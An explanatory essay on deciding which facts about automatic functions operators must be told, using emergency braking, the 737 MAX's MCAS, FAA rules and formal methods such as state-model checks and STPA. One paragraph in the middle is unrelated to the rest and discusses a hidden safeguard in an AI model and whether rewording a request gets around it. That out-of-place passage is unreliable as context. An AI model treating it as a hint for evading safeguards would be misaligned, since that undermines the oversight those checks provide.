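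| Safe on failure | Normally switches off, leaving an ordinary car | Checks guard against an unsafe manoeuvre | Moved the stabilizer on a false reading |
| Operator's part | Keep steering | Let it finish | Keep trimming against it |

Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a car is about to hit something, seems to have most of these features. The braking lasts a few seconds and can only slow the car, and the system normally switches off if its sensors stop working. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that cars with the system and a collision warning run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them.

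But the system can brake for an obstacle that is not there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda CR-Vs and Accords after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. By April 2024 the investigation covered nearly three million vehicles. Honda suggested that some owners who complained did not properly understand the system and its limitations.

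Whether a false activation is harmless depends on how long it lasts and how closely another car is following. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h brakes at 6 metres per second squared for no reason. Another car is 20 metres behind at the same speed, which is too close but common, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the false braking lasts one second, the gap shrinks to about 11 metres. If it lasts three seconds, the cars collide.

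Emergency braking therefore exposes two gaps in the list. "Safe on failure" has to cover systems that act when they should not, as well as those that stop working, and it has to cover people other than the operator. The front car's manual cannot protect the driver behind, who will never read it, so the manufacturer has to make false braking rare, mild or short.

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, requires tests for unnecessary braking. In one test the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in another it passes between two parked cars. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either. The tests are well chosen, but they cover only a small part of what a car's sensors can misread.

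Disclosure still helps the driver in front. In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly cancels the braking, so a driver who knows this can cut a false activation short and tell the dealer which system to check. Otherwise, the driver may report faulty brakes, and a mechanic who inspects them will find nothing wrong.

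## Ways to decide who needs to know

Pressing the accelerator cancels false braking, and this is the one fact about the braking system that would change what a driver does. Designers need to find such facts before an accident reveals them, but their intuition is unreliable because they already know how the function works. They can instead follow a procedure in certification rules, mathematically compare how the machine behaves with what its operator believes, or start from a harmful action and work back to the missing knowledge that would lead someone to take it.

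### The pilot assumed by the certification rules

To certify a large aircraft in the US, a manufacturer describes each system, lists the ways it can go wrong, and shows the FAA that the design meets every applicable rule. Four of those rules largely determine what the crew learns about an automatic function.

| Regulation | What the manufacturer must provide | What engineers must predict |
|---|---|---|
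| 25.672, automatic control systems | A clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot were unaware of it | What an unaware pilot would do |
| 25.1302, equipment the crew uses | Behaviour that is predictable and unambiguous and allows the crew to intervene | What a trained pilot would expect |
| 25.1309, safety assessment | Worse malfunctions made rarer, and timely information about unsafe conditions | How well crews would cope with each malfunction |
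| 25.1322, alerts | Alerts that let the crew identify a problem and choose a response | What crews would notice and understand |

Section 25.672 applies when an aircraft needs an automatic system to meet the rules on how it flies, as the 737 MAX needed MCAS. The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) requires the manufacturer to warn pilots of any failure that "could result in an unsafe condition if the pilot were not aware" of it. The Code of Federal Regulations had the same wording in February 2026.

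An engineer can easily pass a bad design under this rule, even though it seems to test directly who needs to know. The rule concerns failures, but when a vane on the MAX read too high, the MCAS software did exactly what its specification required, so an engineer could conclude that the software hadn't failed. The rule also covers the pilot's response, but in the passage the NTSB quotes, it requires only that "initial counteraction" take no exceptional skill or strength. A thumb switch that stops the first unwanted movement meets that requirement, regardless of what happens if the movement keeps recurring.

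Section 25.1302 has a similar gap. A function that waits five seconds after the pilot stops trimming and then trims again is predictable to someone who has read about it, so nobody can judge whether it meets the rule without first deciding what pilots will have read.

The 2024 safety-assessment rule made the criteria under section 25.1309 more uniform across systems, including engines and flight controls. The FAA's *Control Systems* (2022), a draft guide to the general flight-control rule, lists trim, control feel and stability augmentation among the systems covered, so a function like MCAS belongs in the assessment. But engineers still rank a malfunction partly by how well they expect crews to handle it.

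Section 25.1322 requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, according to a collection of cockpit guidance from the Department of Transportation (2013). Alerts must also remain understandable when several appear together. On the MAX accident flights, most individual alerts worked as designed, but the crews still struggled to work out which problem to deal with first.

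Each of these rules depends on a prediction about pilots that engineers have had no good way to make. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for evaluating how probable human error is with a particular design, and described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory". In 2019 the board thought that better methods probably existed, but that certification did not require them. It recommended that the FAA work with industry and human-factors experts to develop such methods.

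Engineers could remove part of the guesswork by rating each malfunction's severity twice, once for a pilot who knows about the function and once for a pilot who does not. If the severity class changes, the safety case depends on that knowledge, and the function should be covered in the manual and in training. A Boeing engineer asked a similar question about MCAS in 2012. The method still relies on estimates of how each pilot would respond, but it would have exposed the conflict between MCAS's severity rating and the decision to leave it out of the manual.

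### What US law requires manufacturers to disclose

In December 2020, Congress tried to take some of this judgement away from engineers by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure requirement, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, covers any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or airspeed. The manufacturer must give the FAA the system's design details, intended functions and failure modes. The FAA must ensure that the flight manual and the crew operating manual, as applicable, describe how the system operates and what the crew should do if it fails or operates incorrectly.

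The law makes no exception for functions that are simple, weak or rarely active. It therefore covers both MCAS and yaw dampers, although reading about yaw dampers would help few pilots fly better. Covering both seems reasonable, since leaving out a paragraph about MCAS is far more harmful than including an unnecessary one about yaw dampers.

The law would also cover Automatic Thrust Restoration, which increased power on SAS flight 751. But both of its manuals described the system, one in a chapter on noise abatement. A manufacturer could follow the wording of the law and still put the description where nobody would look for it.

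The load reduction device on the MAX's engines probably falls outside this part of the law, because it lets bolts separate and does not command any flight control. Another part requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any condition they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, but the duty to describe systems in the manuals does not cover those conditions. Telling the FAA would also have depended on Boeing recognising that the smoke was that serious, which it was slow to do.

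Manufacturers must also disclose details of autopilots and autothrottles, relevant safety assessments, and any handling problem that would break the rules without corrective software. MCAS was added to correct almost exactly this kind of problem. A manufacturer that knowingly violates these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and an individual who knowingly makes a false statement on its behalf can lose their airline pilot certificate. Neither penalty applies to someone who honestly misjudges what matters. The law also excludes supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to an existing design, often by another company.

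#### The rule the FAA has yet to finish

In January 2024, the FAA proposed a regulation to carry out the law. Under *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), manufacturers would submit safety-critical information within a year of applying for certification or six months before the date they wanted certification, whichever came first. They would then have three business days to report any change that materially altered the information, including one that affected an assumption about human factors or training.

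On Wednesday 30 March 2016, Boeing approved extending MCAS to low speeds. The proposed rule would have required Boeing to report this by Monday 4 April to the FAA itself, not to a Boeing employee acting for the agency. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees.

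The FAA had not finished the regulation by March 2026, when it extended its interim policy for another term. The current notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants for Transport Category*, replaced earlier ones dating back to November 2023. It advises manufacturers to identify the information in their certification plans and update it at agreed milestones. They need not report speculative design changes, but should report a change once it is more likely than not to go ahead. The notice itself is not legally binding, although the 2020 law is.

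The notice is addressed to the FAA's training evaluators as well as its certification engineers. This matters because the official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual had not heard that the system had been extended to low speeds. But the notice reproduces the law's provisions on what manufacturers send to the FAA and omits the one on flight manuals, so it gives manufacturers no standard for how fully to describe a system to pilots.

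The FAA expects the regulation to add little cost because manufacturers already submit most of this information, so the main benefit may be that they have to label it. Boeing had supplied a good deal of information about MCAS but scattered it across so many documents that specialists did not put it together.

Congress also addressed excessive alerts. The U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting* bars the FAA from certifying a new large aircraft unless its alerting system separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The requirement took effect on 27 December 2022 but exempts designs whose makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020.

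### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

The 2020 law identifies systems that pilots should know about, but it doesn't say which facts about them matter. In papers published in 2002 and 2007, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed a method that can. Engineers need four things to use it:

- a machine model, which lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, including automatic events
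- a task specification, which groups those states into classes that the operator has to tell apart
- the operator's model, as the manual and training would produce it
- a list of what the display shows in each state

The engineers run the machine model and the operator's model side by side through every possible sequence of events. The operator's model is inadequate if it ever assigns the machine to the wrong class, leaves out a response the machine can make, or includes one it can't. This typically happens because two states look the same to the operator, but the machine responds differently in each to the same action or the same delay.

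Degani and Heymann also gave an algorithm for finding the smallest adequate model, meaning the least an operator has to know:

1. List every pair of machine states.
2. Mark each pair whose states belong to different task classes.
3. Take each unmarked pair and check what every event does to its two states. If any event leads to a marked pair, mark this pair as well.
4. Repeat the third step until a full pass adds no new marks.
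5. Merge states that have no marks between them into as few groups as possible, making sure that each event leads from one group into a single other group or back to the same one. Each group is one state in the operator's model.

#### A trim system with two states that look alike

A simplified trim system, loosely based on MCAS, has five states. The sensor reading is either normal or high throughout, which keeps the example small.

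| State | Sensor reading | Stabilizer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | Still | Nothing until the pilot presses the trim switch, which leads to B |
| B | Normal | Moving as the pilot commands | The pilot releases the switch, which leads to A |
| C | High | Moving nose-down by itself | The pilot presses the switch, which leads to D |
| D | High | Moving as the pilot commands | The pilot releases the switch, which leads to E |
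| E | High | Still | After five seconds, C begins again, unless the pilot presses the switch first, which leads to D |

Suppose the pilot has to tell whether the stabilizer is still, being moved by the pilot, or moving by itself. The five states make ten pairs, and the second step marks eight of them. The two unmarked pairs are A and E, in which the stabilizer is still, and B and D, in which the pilot is moving it.

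The algorithm then checks what happens if the pilot waits for five seconds. The stabilizer stays still in A but starts moving nose-down in E, and these results belong to different classes, so the algorithm marks A and E as a pair. Releasing the switch leads from B to A and from D to E, so the algorithm marks B and D as well. No two states can be merged, so the pilot needs a model with five states, but the cockpit shows only three different indications.

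The manufacturer can tell pilots that if the stabilizer has moved by itself, it will move again five seconds after they release the switch. A pilot who saw the first movement can then work out that the system is in E and not A. A pilot who missed it, or has just taken over from a colleague, can't work this out and would need an indication, such as a light that comes on while the automatic function is active.

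The manufacturer could instead change the design so that once the function has moved the stabilizer, it can't move it again until the sensor reading returns to normal. The stabilizer then stays still in state E, as it does in A. When the algorithm runs again, A merges with E and B merges with D, leaving a model with three states that match what the pilot sees. Boeing made essentially this change when it redesigned MCAS.

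The calculation does not use the probability of a high reading, so State E counts the same whether it occurs once in a million hours or on every flight. This makes the method useful for functions that rarely activate, which people tend to dismiss for that reason.

#### Where judgement comes back in

The result depends on the task classes, which a person has to choose. If an engineer puts automatic movement and stillness in the same class, perhaps called "trim working normally", the smallest adequate model shrinks to two states, and disclosure is unnecessary under the method. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim encouraged that sort of grouping. The method cannot prevent this mistake, but it puts the choice in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it.

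The right way to class failures also depends on the audience. A pilot might group unwanted trim from a bad vane with unwanted trim from a short circuit, provided that one procedure works for both. A mechanic has to separate them because they need different repairs. An engineer would therefore run the check once for each audience.

A poor answer from Claude Fable 5 might have been an ordinary mistake or, under the original policy, the result of a hidden safeguard, and the user could not tell which. Rewording the request may well fix a mistake but will probably not get around the safeguard. The user therefore needs to know which one occurred, but not the threshold at which the safeguard acts.

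#### "Full control"

Later researchers developed a related test called full control. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, divide events into commands, which the operator gives, observations, which the operator can see, and internal actions, which are hidden. A model gives full control if two conditions hold after every possible sequence of commands and observations:

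commands possible in the machine = commands possible in the model

observations possible in the machine ⊆ observations possible in the model

The operator must know exactly which commands are available and must allow for everything the machine might visibly do. The operator's model may also include observations that cannot occur at that moment.

In the trim example, a pilot who thinks re-trimming has ended the problem does not have full control, because the pilot's model leaves out the second nose-down movement. A pilot who believes only that a still stabilizer might start moving at any time does have full control. That pilot will never be surprised, but can't tell whether the next movement is five seconds away or not coming at all. Full control is therefore the easier standard to meet, and a vague sentence in a manual could be enough, whereas a pilot with the five-state model would also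 know when to act.

Software can find the smallest full-control model automatically. Combéfis and colleagues applied their method to a model of a Boeing 777 autopilot. The software reduced one part from 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions to 25 states and 180 transitions. It also found a possible mode confusion in the airspeed logic. Combéfis and Pecheur, in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, define mode confusion as a situation where the user thinks the system is doing one thing while it is doing another.

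A machine's hidden behaviour can make its responses so unpredictable that no adequate model of it exists. *Learning system abstractions for human operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) describes a method by which software can give the designer a sequence of events that demonstrates the problem. The designer then has to change the machine or its display, because a manual could not solve this problem.

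The size of the smallest model also measures simplicity better than the length of the code does. MCAS had a short rule but required pilots to keep track of a hidden state. An anti-lock brake controller does elaborate calculations, but a driver needs to know little more than to keep pressing the pedal. Even 25 states is a lot for a pilot to remember about one part of an autopilot, so a large model may be a reason to simplify the design before writing the manual.

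### Working back from an unsafe action

State models help less when the danger comes from doing the right things in the wrong order, or from a physical limit that nobody thought to model. In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows what each person or machine controls and what feedback they receive. For each control action, they ask when taking it, omitting it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these.

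Suppose the loss is a crash, and the hazard is more nose-down trim than the pilots can overcome with the control column. One unsafe control action is for the pilots to disconnect the trim motor before removing the nose-down trim, as the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did.

The final step is to explain why competent pilots might do so.

| Possible reason | Remedy | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
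| They do not know that the wheel becomes very hard to turn at high speed | Explain this and let them feel it in a simulator | Disclosure and training |
| Their procedure does not require them to trim fully first | Make full trimming a step before disconnection | Disclosure |
| A new nose-down command follows each correction, so they rush | Stop the function from repeating | Redesign |
| The cutout switches disable the pilots' electric trim along with the automatic trim | Provide a switch for the automatic trim alone | Redesign |

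The first two remedies together make up the disclosure requirement. A general description of MCAS might have left both of them out.

The last remedy in the table had a precedent. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the previous generation of the 737 had a separate cutout switch for automatic trim. On the MAX, either cutout switch disconnected all the electric trim.

STPA can find hazards even when nothing has broken. In northern Virginia, a diagram that included both the data centres' dip counters and the utility's reconnection equipment would have shown two controllers responding to the same faults without information about each other. But the method gives no probabilities, so it produces long, unranked lists of scenarios. The last step also relies on the analysts' imagination.

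#### Does STPA find more?

There is encouraging but limited evidence that STPA finds hazards that older methods miss. In 2014 Leveson and colleagues applied it to the aircraft wheel-brake system used as the worked example in ARP4761, an industry standard for safety assessment. They reported hazards involving software and human behaviour that the standard's analysis had omitted. The comparison is relevant because the FAA accepts correct use of the standard's methods as a way for manufacturers to show compliance. But Leveson invented STPA, and her team had the older analysis to compare against.

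Leveson has also described a blind trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation. Experts in several methods analysed a nuclear plant design without knowing about an incident at a plant of that design. Only the STPA team identified the incident scenario. The blinding makes this better evidence, although it concerns a single incident.

Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, found much less difference between STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines what happens if each part fails. The two methods gave similar results overall for a car's forward collision avoidance system. None of these studies tested whether the findings led to manuals or training that helped anyone, so the case for using STPA to decide on disclosure rests mainly on reasoning.

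### What a correct analysis can still miss

A formal check covers only the states in the model. The trim example has no variable for how far the stabilizer has moved, so the algorithm could not detect that the trim wheel becomes hard to turn. It would give the same result for a function that moved the stabilizer a tenth of a degree and one that moved it to its limit. In the 777 analysis, Combéfis and colleagues could check only parts of the autopilot because the complete model was too large, so they could have missed a confusing interaction between parts they checked separately.

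*Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) describes full-control models as the understanding an operator should have. Their model also assumes that the operator never misses an observation the machine provides. The SAS pilots did not see a changed label in front of them, so a check that counted the label as an observation would have passed a display that failed in practice.

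Engineers can include human error in the analysis. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews methods for automatically exploring combinations of machine conditions and human behaviour. Some of these methods generate likely errors, such as skipping or repeating a step, and check whether the system remains safe. This would be a useful test of a disclosure. If skipping one step of the new procedure leads to a crash, safety depends too heavily on the disclosure.

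People also forget what they have learned, particularly about events they may never face. In a 1998 review of research on skill retention, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The studies covered many kinds of task, so the figure doesn't predict how many pilots would forget a particular warning, but it does suggest that reading one bulletin is poor preparation for an event several years later. If a safety assessment relies on pilots knowing a fact, it should also specify how often they will practise using it.

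### Telling people or changing the design

Each of these methods can lead to a choice between informing the operator and removing the need to inform them. Safety standards generally rank the second option higher. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, ranks eliminating a hazard through design first, where possible, and places warning devices, procedures and training lower. American product-liability law has a similar ordering. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a manufacturer should design out a risk if it reasonably can and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place.

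In the earlier example, a function malfunctions once in a million flight hours and half of all crews fail to handle it, which shows how much risk can remain after a warning.

| Change | Malfunctions per hour | Crews who fail | Losses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Disclosure and training | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Second sensor | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Both | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁹ |

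Disclosure prevents four out of five losses here, a large benefit for a few pages and a training session. The remaining rate is still 100 times the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹. The second sensor reduces the rate much more than disclosure does, but meeting the limit requires both changes.

Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, point out that "use both sensors" is an incomplete instruction for a redesign. Engineers must first decide which failure is worse. The function should act when either sensor reads high if the main danger is that it fails to act when needed, but only when both read high if the main danger is that it acts on a false reading.

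A redesign can also create something new to disclose. When two sensors disagree, a function like MCAS can only switch itself off, and Bergstra and Burgess argued that pilots would then need simulator training in flying the MAX without it. A third sensor would let the system identify and ignore one bad reading, making that training less important. The training was probably less urgent than they feared, judging by how the MAX later flew in tests with MCAS off. Congress nevertheless decided in 2022 that the MAX should eventually have a third angle-of-attack value, calculated from other data, and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

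Disclosure has the clear advantage of speed. The FAA sent airlines its directive on faulty vanes nine days after the Lion Air crash, whereas the approved redesign took two years. A bulletin is the obvious first response to a newly discovered danger, but it can make a bad design seem acceptable for too long. The MAX kept flying because the FAA assumed that, after the directive, 99 crews in 100 would cope with a faulty vane.

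The FAA could have tested that assumption by giving airline crews the directive and then simulating a false vane reading in a simulator session, without telling them when to expect it. It would have taken about 300 crews to confirm a 99 percent success rate, but far fewer to reveal a much lower one. If half of all crews were going to fail, ten in a row would have succeeded only about one time in 1,000.
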